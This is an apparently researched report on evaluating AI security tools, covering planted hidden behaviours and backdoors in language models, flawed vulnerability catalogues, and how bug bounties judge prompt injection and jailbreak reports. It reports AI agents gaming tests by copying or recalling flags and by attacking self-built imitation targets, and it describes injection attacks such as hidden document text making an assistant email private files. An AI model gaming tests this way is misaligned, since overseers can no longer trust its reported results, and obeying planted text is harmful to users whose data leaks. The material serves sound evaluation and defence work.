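The best comparison model may be one that has had similar training without the fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses five pairs of faulty and comparison models. In one pair, the faulty model does the first 25–60% of a list of tasks and stops. Its partner, which serves the same purpose as a hardened twin, learned from the same requests but with good answers. If an auditor compared the faulty model with the untrained original instead, some of the differences might come from the extra training and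 be unrelated to the fault.

### Are trained-in faults too easy to find?

Critics of these collections worry that planted faults will be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. The training data for a planted fault are often about little besides that fault, so they may leave traces in the model that a fault from ordinary training would not.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides the main evidence that planting a fault leaves detectable traces in a model. It covers 33 models with planted beliefs or habits. The researchers gave each model and its original version the opening words of 10,000 random web texts, averaged the difference in internal activity between the two, and translated it into words. For a model trained to love cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the texts weren't about cats.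 An AI investigator with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but sometimes weakened the planted fault too.

A backdoored model in TrojAI always continued the word "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer" because it had seen the phrase so often in training. Anyone could find part of the trigger by letting the model complete ordinary text, so the designers had to make the backdoors subtler in later rounds.

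Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often, since a stronger quirk would be easier to find. For the most realistic versions, they altered part of the data from a late stage of an open model's original training and reran that stage, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else.

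The realistic versions were usually among the hardest to diagnose. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity, identified the quirk about 11% of the time in these versions, compared with an average of 41% for all the trained models. This supports the critics, at least for small models and tools that examine their internal activity.

Simply adding unrelated data was less reliable than the earlier work suggested. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder for the oracles to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

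A fault can also be hard to find for artificial reasons. Szablewski and colleagues trained another 96 models on the output of models that had been trained to have a quirk or instructed to show one. Those that learned from trained models were correctly diagnosed 16% of the time, less often than the average trained model, but copying a quirky model is not a natural way to acquire a fault. Wang and colleagues found that careless training can also hide a fault. On the cake-baking models and others with similar quirks, one common tool for reading internal activity worked better when the model had kept more of its original abilities. Results on their medical models were mixed.

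The objection also applies to chat-based tools. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the AuditBench models that were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. On the models trained on conversations, with the stricter training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that tested its tools only on the first group would be far too confident in them.

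Defenders of planted faults reply that natural misbehaviour is worse for testing. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that the truth about natural misbehaviour is often unknown and other influences are hard to control. This is a good reason to use planted faults, but it doesn't make them realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues admit that they don't know which of their training methods best resembles future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of test model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend the same, with the behaviour equally strong in each model.

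None of this work compares a planted fault with a natural one of the same type and strength, so nobody knows how much easier planted faults are to find. Some may even be harder to find, because models with planted faults can be trained to deny them, which ordinary training doesn't usually do. TrojAI's natural trojans show that some accidental faults are similar enough to planted ones to trigger the same detectors, but not what share of them are. For now, a tool that fails on easy planted faults probably isn't worth buying, and one that succeeds needs harder tests.

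## How a catalogue becomes wrong or misleading

A vulnerability catalogue can mislead even when every attack in it works. Its makers may have overlooked some flaws, replaced the model, or planted something that only imitates the flaw they name. Testers may know in advance which flaws to look for. A long list may also contain few distinct flaws.

### Flaws that the list leaves out

If a scanner reports a native flaw that the catalogue omits, a scorer who relies on the catalogue marks a correct finding as a false alarm.

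Suppose a system has 20 planted flaws and 5 native ones that nobody has noticed. A scanner makes 22 reports, of which 16 are planted flaws, 4 are native flaws and 2 are mistakes. The catalogue lists only the planted flaws, so the native ones are counted as false alarms and the scanner's measured precision is 16 ÷ 22, or 73%. Its true precision is 20 ÷ 22, or 91%. If the developer then removes the rules that found the four native flaws, the measured precision rises to 89%, but the scanner now misses four real flaws that it used to find.

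The repaired version of a test system may also have a flaw that its makers missed. *VAST* (Wan, 2026) describes a program that turns published vulnerability reports into test systems for AI attackers. Each system has a switch that turns on a repair. In one, a gateway controls access to a protected web page, and the repair makes it reject some disguised addresses. Wan read the code and concluded that another kind of address could pass the check and still reach the page. Wan withdrew the system without trying the attack. A scanner that reported a flaw in the repaired version would have lost points, though the report would probably have been correct.

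An answer key can also omit a second correct answer. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 cases in which a real project might use an outside component with a known vulnerability. AI agents had to decide whether the vulnerability affected the project and, if not, choose the reason. In five cases, GPT-5.5 answered that an attack would need an unusual setting, while the reason in the key was that the project never reaches the vulnerable code. The researchers reviewed these cases and found that both reasons fitted four of them, because the default settings don't lead to the vulnerable code but other settings could. The benchmark's rules allow only one reason, so all four answers counted as wrong.

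To repair this, a scorer can check by hand every report that matches no entry and add the real flaws to the next version of the catalogue. The scorer should do this for all the tools before rescoring any of them. Otherwise the catalogue gains only the flaws that one tool found, which raises that tool's recall relative to the others and makes the answer key more circular, because the tool is scored partly against its own findings.

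### A new model in an old system

Some planted flaws depend on what a language model writes, so they can change when somebody replaces the model. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues classified 221 real vulnerabilities from 50 popular agent programs. In 52 of these vulnerabilities, the software passed the model's output to a tool without properly checking it. To exploit such a flaw, an attacker has to get the model to write something harmful.

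CVE-2024-23751 is a flaw in LlamaIndex, a code library that can turn plain-English questions into database commands. If a user asked to delete a table and the model wrote the command, the library ran it. Suppose a test system contains a copy of this flaw, and its maker switches to a model that refuses such requests. The attack in the catalogue now fails, but the library would still run any command the model gave it. A scanner that reads the code and reports the missing check is correct, but a scorer who only repeats the attack will think the flaw is gone.

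A new model can also make a flaw exploitable for the first time. Seven of the 221 vulnerabilities were in the parser, the code that extracts the requested action from the model's text, and only particular model outputs triggered them. A model that formats its answers differently could trigger a parser fault that the old model never did. An unsafe tool could also become exploitable when a more capable model is able to use it, as happened with GPT-4 in WithSecure's banking chatbot.

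Makers can limit the damage by testing the software and the model separately. Feeding a harmful command straight to the tool, in place of the model's output, can confirm that the check is still missing whichever model is installed. Makers can then repeat the full attack with the live model and record how often it succeeds. Those who use an open model, as OWASP does in Basileak, can also keep a copy of the exact version. A provider may retire a hosted model, so entries that depend on one need a date and a fresh test after every change to the model.

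### Flaws that only imitate the real thing

A planted flaw can pass every automatic check without containing the weakness it claims to have. Wan's collection had 88 topics, each a kind of flaw in a particular business setting, and according to its records every version had passed four checks:

- An ordinary user could do ordinary work.
- A known attack succeeded.
- Incomplete attacks failed.
- The repair blocked the known attack and left ordinary work undisturbed.

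In November 2026, after running several experiments, Wan read the code of 12 later additions line by line. Wan withdrew seven of them and kept the other five only in limited form. These are some of the findings:

| Claimed flaw | What the code did | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A user gains administrator rights through a software updater | Returned a message that the attacker's command had run, but never ran it | Withdrawn |
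| A user reads a file reserved for the administrator | Returned a copy from memory without opening the file | Withdrawn |
| An attacker defeats Kerberos, a login system for company networks | Looked up a random token in a list, with no real Kerberos code | Withdrawn |
| An attacker uses a leaked password to move to another machine | Leaked and accepted the password, but both "machines" were parts of one program | Kept as a test of leaked passwords |
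| A user takes over another user's terminal | Trusted a false identity, but there was no terminal | Kept as a test of false identity |

An agent that "gained administrator rights" in the first of these systems had only sent a request that the program accepted. The same command might have failed on a real machine. Wan's separate test uses a real Linux system, where the updater does run with administrator rights. Three AI models succeeded there in 16 of 18 attempts, so the weakness can be tested properly.

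Wan checked the remaining 76 topics mainly with an automatic search for the expected pieces of code, which is weaker evidence. Such a search could match the fake updater flaw, because its program contained a real instruction to run a command, even though that command does nothing. There may therefore be more imitations among the 76, though probably a smaller share than seven in 12, because many of the 12 were meant to imitate networks or operating systems, which are harder to build than a missing permission check.

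AI agents often make the same substitution when they reproduce a flaw. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the CVE numbers of 30 flaws in routers, cameras and similar devices. The agents had to find the device's software, get it running and trigger the flaw. In 204 of 450 runs (45.3%), they wrote a program with a similar flaw and attacked that instead. In 14 of the 15 runs on one Xiaomi flaw, the agents assumed that the software wasn't available to download and built imitation servers. In the other run, the agent checked and found that it was available.

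Catalogue makers who build entries with AI tools, as Ganesan did, should check for such substitutions. He and his colleagues gave no credit for the last two stages of the task unless the agent had run the device's real software. They also required the scorer to cite a file or log line for every point it gave. A catalogue could require similar evidence, such as a record that the program opened the protected file. A person should also read the code, because Wan's imitations passed all four automatic checks.

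### Testers who already have the answer

An AI agent can score a point without carrying out an attack. It may reproduce a published solution from its training data, look one up, or come across the answer in the test system's own files.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag challenges. The agents recovered 1,056 flags, and the researchers traced how they got each one:

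| Source of the flag | Share |
|---|---|
| An attack that the agent carried out | 72.9% |
| The agent's own reasoning, confirmed by a person | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

In the last group, 151 flags were exposed in the test environment, while agents had remembered or looked up only 17. Careless preparation was therefore a much bigger problem than leaked solutions, at least in these four collections.

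Some of the 17 cases are blatant. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target website, so it found the organisers' public write-up and copied the flag. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was supposed to examine. It wrote that the challenge was well known and gave the correct flag anyway.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags from observed attacks, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. They print these drops as percentages, but their totals are consistent with percentage points. The models' ranking also changed, so the shortcuts could affect which model a buyer chose. This count is strict because it also excludes answers that an agent worked out legitimately.

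The classification also has errors. The researchers used AI judges to read the records, and security experts checked 92 of the verdicts. The experts agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine, but only 86.7% of the verdicts that the agent hadn't demonstrated one. Some cases are hard even for a person to judge. For example, an agent that searches a program file for readable text may be doing a sensible analysis or may just stumble on the flag. A simple search for suspicious commands didn't distinguish the two groups, since it picked out 28.2% of the flags from real attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported ones.

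Makers can prevent some of these shortcuts by generating a new secret for every installation. The flags that Claude and DeepSeek produced would then have been wrong. But a new secret doesn't help if it is also exposed in the files, so makers need to search the tester's side of the system for it before each test. It also doesn't stop an agent that remembers the method. Juice Shop's solutions are public, and an agent that has learned them can carry out a genuine attack without discovering anything.

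Shi and colleagues tried to prevent the agents from finding the answers. They ran each agent in a sealed container without the answer key, and removed the project's version history, which might have revealed a later fix. No test program ran inside the container, so the agent couldn't tamper with one. The agents could search the web, but the researchers had labelled the cases by hand and the labels weren't yet public.

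The researchers also checked whether the models might have learned the answers from the public discussions behind the cases. Only three of the 75 discussions covered whether an attack was possible, and none contained the label. The researchers then asked two models to complete passages from 19 of the discussions. The 38 attempts produced one exact match, which only repeated a title already in the prompt. This is reassuring about those two models, but the researchers tested nine in total, and a model can have learned a conclusion without being able to reproduce the text.

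Publishing a benchmark's answers makes it less reliable, because an agent with web access could look them up and future models may train on them. The paper prints the answers to four cases, and the researchers planned to include the labels in the data they released. Anyone who wants to use the benchmark long-term will have to block web access and keep adding unpublished cases.

Milner and colleagues cite an earlier project, CTFusion, that compared old challenges with new ones. Agents solved 14.4% of a reused collection but 6.3% of challenges from live competitions. The new challenges may simply have been harder. However, giving one agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from public solutions.

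### Many entries, few different flaws

A large catalogue can contain the same flaw many times under different names. After the audit, Wan's collection had 1,387 test systems, but 1,028 of them were variants of the others with different random details. The systems covered 81 topics, ten of which had the same missing ownership check, built from one template and set in different kinds of business. Wan sorted the topics into 72 families and noted that 11 of these relied on the same trick, stealing a secret key and using it to sign a request. Counting those 11 as one leaves 62 families.

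Repeating the same vulnerability makes a score look more certain than it is. If a tool finds the missing ownership check in all ten businesses, a scorer might report 10 successes out of 10, for which the 95% Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. But if the ten copies always succeed or fail together, they count as only one success out of one, and the interval runs from 21% to 100%.

Entries can also be alike because they share an obstacle that has little to do with the flaw. Wan put the same business steps, such as creating records and opening a draft, in front of ten different flaws. Three AI models had to complete these steps before they could attack, and they succeeded in only 12 of 90 attempts. With a guide to the steps, they succeeded in 76 of 90. The low score had therefore mostly measured whether the models could work out one procedure, rather than how well they could exploit the ten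 flaws.

One of the models, GLM-5.3, improved from 5 successes in 30 tests to 28. If the guide had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of such a one-sided result would be about 1 in 4 million. Wan also grouped the tests into their ten families, which makes the chance about 1 in 500. The guide clearly helped either way, but with a smaller improvement, whether the result was convincing could easily depend on the grouping.

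Makers should therefore publish the number of distinct mechanisms as well as the number of entries. Scorers can also give each family equal weight. Wan also froze the key-stealing template, so any new system that uses it counts only as a variant.

### Do planted flaws resemble native ones?

A catalogue could avoid all these mistakes and still be a poor guide to real products if its planted flaws differ from those developers leave by accident. Researchers have studied this problem for longer in ordinary software than in AI agents.

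*LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) presented a way to plant large numbers of bugs in a program automatically, to measure how many bugs a tool misses and how many false alarms it raises. LAVA looks for input bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. It then adds a check elsewhere in the code, so that the program corrupts its own memory if those bytes have a certain value. The bugs seemed difficult at first. Many popular tools detected only 2% of them, according to NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*.

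Five years later, the fuzzers that Bundt and colleagues tested found all 137 planted bugs in one version of a data-processing tool. Simple techniques were often enough, because many of LAVA's bugs depend on just one comparison each, between the input and a fixed value. A fuzzer can collect the fixed values in a program's code and try them as input, or split the comparison into smaller ones and guess the value one byte at a time. These techniques suit LAVA's bugs particularly well, which may help to explain why the fuzzers weren't as successful with native bugs.

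Later versions of LAVA used harder conditions, such as requiring three parts of the input to satisfy an equation. Bundt and colleagues showed that this made the bugs harder to find, but they were still much easier to find than native ones. They recommended that researchers stop using LAVA-M, the best-known collection of LAVA bugs.

Bugs planted in less accessible places are harder to verify. A version of LAVA put 97 bugs in an image decoder, at the edge of the code that earlier tests had reached, and the fuzzers found only one. Nobody had an input that triggered these bugs, and some may have been impossible to trigger, although the test may look more realistic. The makers of a planted flaw need a known route to it so that they can prove it works. Automatic methods tend to choose easy routes, but people who plant flaws by hand can choose a longer one and keep the proof private.

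For AI agents, the study by Shen and colleagues offers a way to compare the kinds of flaw, though not their difficulty. It sorts the 221 real vulnerabilities into 14 types and traces them to 16 root causes in seven components:

| Component | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | 95 | 43% |
| Tools | 68 | 31% |
| Presentation (how the program displays results) | 29 | 13% |
| Retrieval of documents | 12 | 5% |
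| Parser | 7 | 3% |
| Prompt management | 5 | 2% |
| Language model | 3 | 1% |
| Outside the program | 2 | 1% |

The most common types were code injection (48), path traversal (39) and failures to check identity or permission (35). Only 82 of the vulnerabilities, or 37%, were specific to agents. The other 139 were mistakes that developers also make in software without a language model.

Catalogues for AI agents tend to emphasise newer attacks. In Ganesan's Damn Vulnerable MCP Server, five of the ten challenges involve prompt injection or deceptive tools, but none of Shen and colleagues' 16 root causes covers tool poisoning, rug pulls or tool shadowing. Kyze-Labs comes closer to the real mix of vulnerabilities because it also has challenges on SQL injection and path traversal.

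This doesn't prove that Ganesan chose badly. The cases that Shen and colleagues discuss in detail date from 2023 and 2024, and MCP was released only in late 2024, so their collection probably includes little about attacks on MCP tools. The collection also depends on what people report and what developers accept. LlamaIndex's developers said that flaws in its database feature generally don't qualify for a bounty or a CVE number, because users are responsible for using it safely. If other developers take the same view, public records will undercount flaws that depend on a model. A catalogue meant to prepare people for new attacks should include a larger share of these flaws than public records do, but one meant to predict a scanner's performance on today's products should have a mix closer to what those products contain.

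Repairs differ as well, because developers of real agents often fail to remove a flaw completely. They tried to repair 159 of the 221 vulnerabilities, but 43 of those remained exploitable. In LangChain, a popular library for building agents, one feature ran code that the model wrote. The developers blocked some dangerous instructions, researchers found ways round the block, and the developers blocked more. Eventually they moved the feature to a package marked as experimental.

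Makers could imitate this by adding half-repaired versions of some flaws, between the vulnerable version and the twin. A scanner that treats any filter as a complete repair would then lose points. Kyze-Labs' intermediate and advanced settings already work much like this.

### What a high score supports

Suppose a scanner finds 36 of 40 planted flaws and raises few false alarms on their twins. If the flaws are genuine and distinct, this is good evidence that the scanner can recognise those mechanisms in code like the test system's. The same score shows that an AI attacker can carry out the attacks, provided the secrets were new and somebody has checked how the attacker got them. If the attacker already knew the solutions, the score doesn't show that it can discover flaws.

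To apply the score to real products, a buyer has to adjust for their mixture of flaws. If the scanner finds 90% of agent-specific flaws and 40% of ordinary ones, its recall is 80% on a catalogue where 80% of the entries are agent-specific. With the mixture that Shen and colleagues found, 37% agent-specific and 63% ordinary, its recall would be about 59%. A buyer can make this correction only if the scorer publishes separate results for each kind of flaw.

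The correction assumes that native flaws are as easy to find as planted flaws of the same kind. LAVA's history suggests that native flaws are often harder to find, so 59% is better treated as an optimistic estimate.

Catalogue scores are more reliable for comparing two versions of the same scanner than for comparing scanners of different designs. The catalogue's biases affect both versions in much the same way, but its choice of flaws may favour one design over another. If a high-scoring scanner reports nothing on a live product, the buyer has some reason to think the product lacks the simpler flaws in the catalogue, but it may still have others.

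## How a bug bounty handles a flaw in a live AI product

Nobody has a catalogue of the vulnerabilities in a live product, so when an outsider reports a flaw, the company has to decide whether it is real, whether it is new, whether the rules cover it and how serious it is. Security teams call this triage. It can be fairly routine in ordinary software, since the same input usually produces the same result and a developer can find the faulty code. Triage can be harder with a language model, because the same input may produce different results and the developer may not be able to trace the flaw to specific code.

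In a hypothetical case, a company sells an office assistant that can read shared documents and send email. A researcher finds that it sometimes obeys hidden text in a document, so when a customer asks for a summary, the assistant may email the customer's private files to a stranger.

### What companies agree to consider

The researcher first needs somewhere to send the report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 AI vendors receive such reports. They took the vendors from the market research firm Gartner's lists for nine kinds of AI product. For each vendor, they searched the files where websites publish security contacts, the platforms that run bug bounties for other companies, and the wider web.

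They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 8% gave only a contact address. In their policies, 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws or AI products. Companies that develop models did best, with 48% mentioning AI and 8% having no reporting channel. Among companies that make data science platforms, 68% had no channel.

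A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI rules in its policy but fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Researchers can't count on this, and they have to do the work before they find out whether the company will accept the report.

Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies put each type of AI flaw in scope (the company will consider it) or out of scope. These are some of the counts:

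| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Missing or faulty authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small because most policies don't mention most types of flaw. Prompt injection is in scope in 10 of 14 mentions (71%), but even if each of those ten came from a different vendor, they would account for less than 4% of the 264 vendors.

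Companies readily accept flaws that they define by the damage caused, such as access to someone else's data, but are much less willing to accept complaints about what the model says. The researcher with the office assistant would therefore do better to report that an outsider can obtain customers' files than to report "a prompt injection", although both descriptions are correct.

Some vendors explained their exclusions. Eight wanted clearer evidence of harm, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model. Five objected that researchers couldn't reproduce the results consistently, four accepted the risk as low, and two said there was nothing they could directly fix.

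The second reason is hard to dispute, because few AI products have an exact specification. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) describes the intended behaviour of a typical AI feature as "respond helpfully to user input". An unhelpful response may therefore be a bug, or just something the model has always done.

Companies disagree about whether revealing a system prompt counts as a vulnerability. The rules that Google (2023) published for its AI products put it in scope only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Microsoft doesn't consider it a vulnerability, so a player who gets the invoice agent in FinBot, the insecure vendor-payment system, to reveal its confidential rules could reasonably think they had learned to find a flaw, even though the same result in a Microsoft product wouldn't qualify.

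### Where the large AI companies draw the line

OpenAI has two public programmes. Its Security Bug Bounty covers conventional flaws, such as one that lets users reach data beyond their permissions. In March 2026 it announced a Safety Bug Bounty for harm that may not count as a security flaw. The safety programme covers agents that do something harmful, in particular when an attacker has hijacked them with planted text (OpenAI, 2026). It also accepts reports of leaked OpenAI proprietary information and of ways round account bans. Staff may move a report to the other programme if a researcher submits it to the wrong one.

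OpenAI's safety programme excludes jailbreaks, such as those that only make a model use rude language or repeat something anyone could find with a search engine, to use OpenAI's examples. But OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular dangers, including biological ones. Other problems may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI could take specific steps to correct them.

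This scope is broader than OpenAI's in 2023, when the company asked researchers to send all model safety issues through a separate form, outside the bounty. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company's reason was that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The condition about specific steps partly reflects that reasoning.

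Google also excludes jailbreaks. Two of its employees, Brown and Jaycox (2024), gave three reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so the harm is hard to assess. Staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so Google might never be able to stop them all. Instead, Google planned to offer selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks.

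In October 2025, Google launched a separate bug bounty programme for AI flaws. Its managers admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" before then, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The programme concentrates on attacks that change a victim's account or steal sensitive data.

Anthropic pays for jailbreaks only if they are universal, meaning they work on a wide range of questions. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers biological threats, and participants try to get past a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic gives participants a list of harmful questions and grades the model's answers on detail and accuracy.

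The question list removes much of the uncertainty about what counts as a flaw. Like the proof of success in a catalogue entry, it sets the test before anyone attempts the attack. It also limits what the programme can find, since a jailbreak that only helps with computer crime, for example, would earn nothing. Anthropic still makes the final decision on each report, and participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

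### Testing without hurting anyone

A live AI product has real customers, so OpenAI authorises testing only if researchers avoid violating privacy, disrupting systems, destroying data or harming user experience. People can attack a deliberately insecure test system without these restrictions because its data are synthetic.

The researcher in the example can follow such rules by opening two accounts, one to plant the document and one to act as the victim. An instruction on a public web page is harder to contain, because other people's agents may read it too. If an agent uses MCP to reach another company's service, OpenAI also requires the researcher to comply with that company's terms.

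Jailbreak testers have to ask the model for dangerous information, which looks just like misuse. Anthropic therefore gives accepted participants free access, for authorised testing only, to a version that matches its latest model and filters. This also makes flaws easier to reproduce, because the tester and the company can work on the same system.

### Seeing the flaw for themselves

After the researcher submits the report, the company's staff try to reproduce the attack. Someone who tests an open insecure system can record its exact version and settings, but a customer testing a live product often doesn't know which version of the model replied or what instructions the company had given it.

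Brown and Jaycox say that Google sometimes can't reproduce a flaw even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. Closely related models can respond differently to the same text, and further training can make a flaw disappear and later return. Even if nothing has changed, Google's staff can't tell whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts.

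That last possibility is expensive to rule out:

| How often the attack works | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it work |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

Few companies would make 299 attempts to check one report, particularly if each takes several minutes and the report might be false. OpenAI limits the work by requiring that a hijacked agent misbehave at least 50% of the time. If an attack fails five times in a row, staff can be fairly confident that it doesn't qualify.

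The 50% rule is inexact because OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the number of attempts. If the staff try ten times and require at least five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail 17% of the time. Equally good reports of attacks near the threshold could therefore get different decisions.

A more serious objection is that an attack can do great harm even if it succeeds well below 50% of the time. If the hidden text works on the office assistant 10% of the time and 1,000 customers ask for a summary, about 100 of them lose their files, and the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which ones.

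OpenAI seems to leave some room for such cases. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, quotes a more flexible condition from the programme's rules. OpenAI will accept "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher shows that the result wasn't a fluke. A log of 20 successes in 200 attempts should show this, but a researcher who had read only the announcement might never submit it.

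### Deciding whether it is new

Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. OpenAI has promised credit to the first person who reports a unique vulnerability that leads to a change in code or configuration. Both rules require the company to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw.

Suppose a second researcher gets the office assistant to leak files by hiding text in a calendar invitation instead of a document. If the company makes the assistant ask for confirmation before it emails a new address, that repair stops both attacks. The rule of counting repairs, which works well for catalogues, then makes the second report a duplicate. But if the company only filters hidden text out of documents, the attack through the invitation still works, and the second researcher has a good claim to a separate award.

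The makers of a test system can find out whether two reports describe the same flaw by making the repair and repeating every attack. A company running a bug bounty often has to answer the second researcher before it has chosen a repair. It also has a financial reason to call the second report a duplicate, and the researcher usually can't see the first report to check.

Duplicate jailbreaks are even harder to identify, because two different stories that persuade a model to give forbidden advice may exploit the same weakness in its weights or two separate ones, and nobody can change a line of code to find out. Counting every wording as new would let a researcher collect awards for small variations, while counting all jailbreaks as one would mean paying only the first reporter, even if someone later found a completely different method. Google's difficulty with this is understandable, but Anthropic's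 programme shows that it is still possible to pay for jailbreaks. Requiring a method to work on many questions leaves far fewer candidates to compare.

### How serious it is and what it pays

The company then rates the flaw's severity. Microsoft (2023) introduced a severity table for AI flaws so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss them in the same terms. For prompt injection, the rating depends on what the attacker gains and how much the victim has to do. Microsoft rates an attack as critical if it steals another user's data without any action by that user, and as important, one level lower, if the user has to click something.

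Microsoft would probably rate the office assistant's flaw important under this scheme, because the customer has to ask for a summary. If the assistant read every new document automatically, Microsoft would rate the same hidden-text flaw critical. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is, so a low success rate might reduce the rating.

Other ratings depend on how secret the stolen material is. Copying a model through its answers is rated critical if the model's weights are confidential and low if they are already public. Microsoft does not rate the severity of harmful content reports. It decides only whether they are in scope, considering how detailed the model's response was and whether the information was already available.

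Piao and colleagues found only 33 programmes with public prices. Of these, 20 paid for AI flaws on the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No company's top award for an AI flaw exceeded its top award for an ordinary one.

OpenAI's security programme pays much more than its safety programme. When the safety programme opened to the public, it paid up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Reports at that level also had to recommend a remedy. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the security programme's rates since November. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns a base award of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.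 Bonuses for good reports and for loyal researchers can bring the total to $172,000.

The $100,000 maximum dates from March 2025, when OpenAI raised it from $20,000, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported. The November change mainly helps researchers whose finds earn less than the maximum. The midpoints of the award ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

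Because the maximums differ so much, the reward may depend heavily on which team handles a report. The safety programme covers a hijacked agent that sends out a customer's files, for example, but this is also a conventional breach of confidentiality. Google handles the same overlap by having one panel judge all reports and pay the highest amount that either its abuse or its security table allows. SecurityWeek reports that Google's AI programme pays up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. TechRadar puts the overall maximum at $30,000.

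The scope and the awards together give a rough idea of what each company most wants to hear about:

| Programme | Hijacked agent that leaks a customer's files | Jailbreak | Highest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | In scope, normally if it works at least 50% of the time | Only in private campaigns | $7,500 |
| Google, AI products | In scope | Out of scope | $20,000 to $30,000 |
| Anthropic, model safety | Out of scope | Universal ones on biological threats | $35,000 |

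### Repairing a flaw with no faulty line

The maker of the office assistant could repair the flaw in several ways, some easier to check than others. It could stop the assistant from emailing strangers, or have the customer confirm each message. Both are rules in ordinary code, which a tester can check by sending a forbidden request straight to the mail tool. The company could also filter out hidden text, or train the model to ignore instructions in documents, but these repairs might only make the attack succeed less often.

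Suppose the company retrains the model and repeats the researcher's attack 60 times without a success. Its true success rate is probably below 5%, since an attack with a 5% success rate would fail 60 times in a row only 4.6% of the time. This estimate applies only to the researcher's wording, and an attacker who knows that wording has stopped working will try another.

The most reliable repair, stopping the assistant from emailing new people, also makes it much less useful. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a general distinction between a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, and an abuse risk, which is often inherent to a product feature. Google thinks it should often keep such a feature and add protections against large-scale misuse. This is sensible for a feature like sending email, but it could also become an excuse not to fix a flaw, since a company can describe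 almost any flaw as part of a feature.

Many AI products use another company's model, so the company may not control the faulty part. The maker of the office assistant, for example, could add a confirmation step but couldn't retrain the model. If the model's developer never hears about the attack, other products built on the model may have the same problem. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies using another developer's model either forward relevant reports to that developer or tell researchers whose model they use and where to report flaws in it.

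OpenAI's rule about credit, which requires a change in "code or configuration", is also hard to apply here. Adding a confirmation step plainly changes the code, but it isn't obvious that retraining a model counts. A researcher could find a real flaw and prompt an improvement without clearly meeting the condition.

Google's first year suggests that AI reports can be useful despite these difficulties. Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led a product team to take protective measures. Brown and Jaycox say this is similar to the rate across Google's whole bug bounty. Google paid more than $50,000 for AI reports that year, and by October 2025 its total had passed $430,000.

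### Are the limits reasonable?

The June 2026 essay argues that the programmes are too narrow and too cautious. It proposes that companies pay for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm and isn't simply the user's mistake, including jailbreaks that produce dangerous information. It calls OpenAI's 50% rule far too demanding and favours accepting much lower rates, perhaps even a single success, because a terrorist group that wanted help with a weapon would need only one.

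The essay also criticises how little OpenAI had paid. At the time, the safety programme's page showed that OpenAI had rewarded six flaws since July 2025 and that the average award over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have interpreted its rules narrowly to save money.

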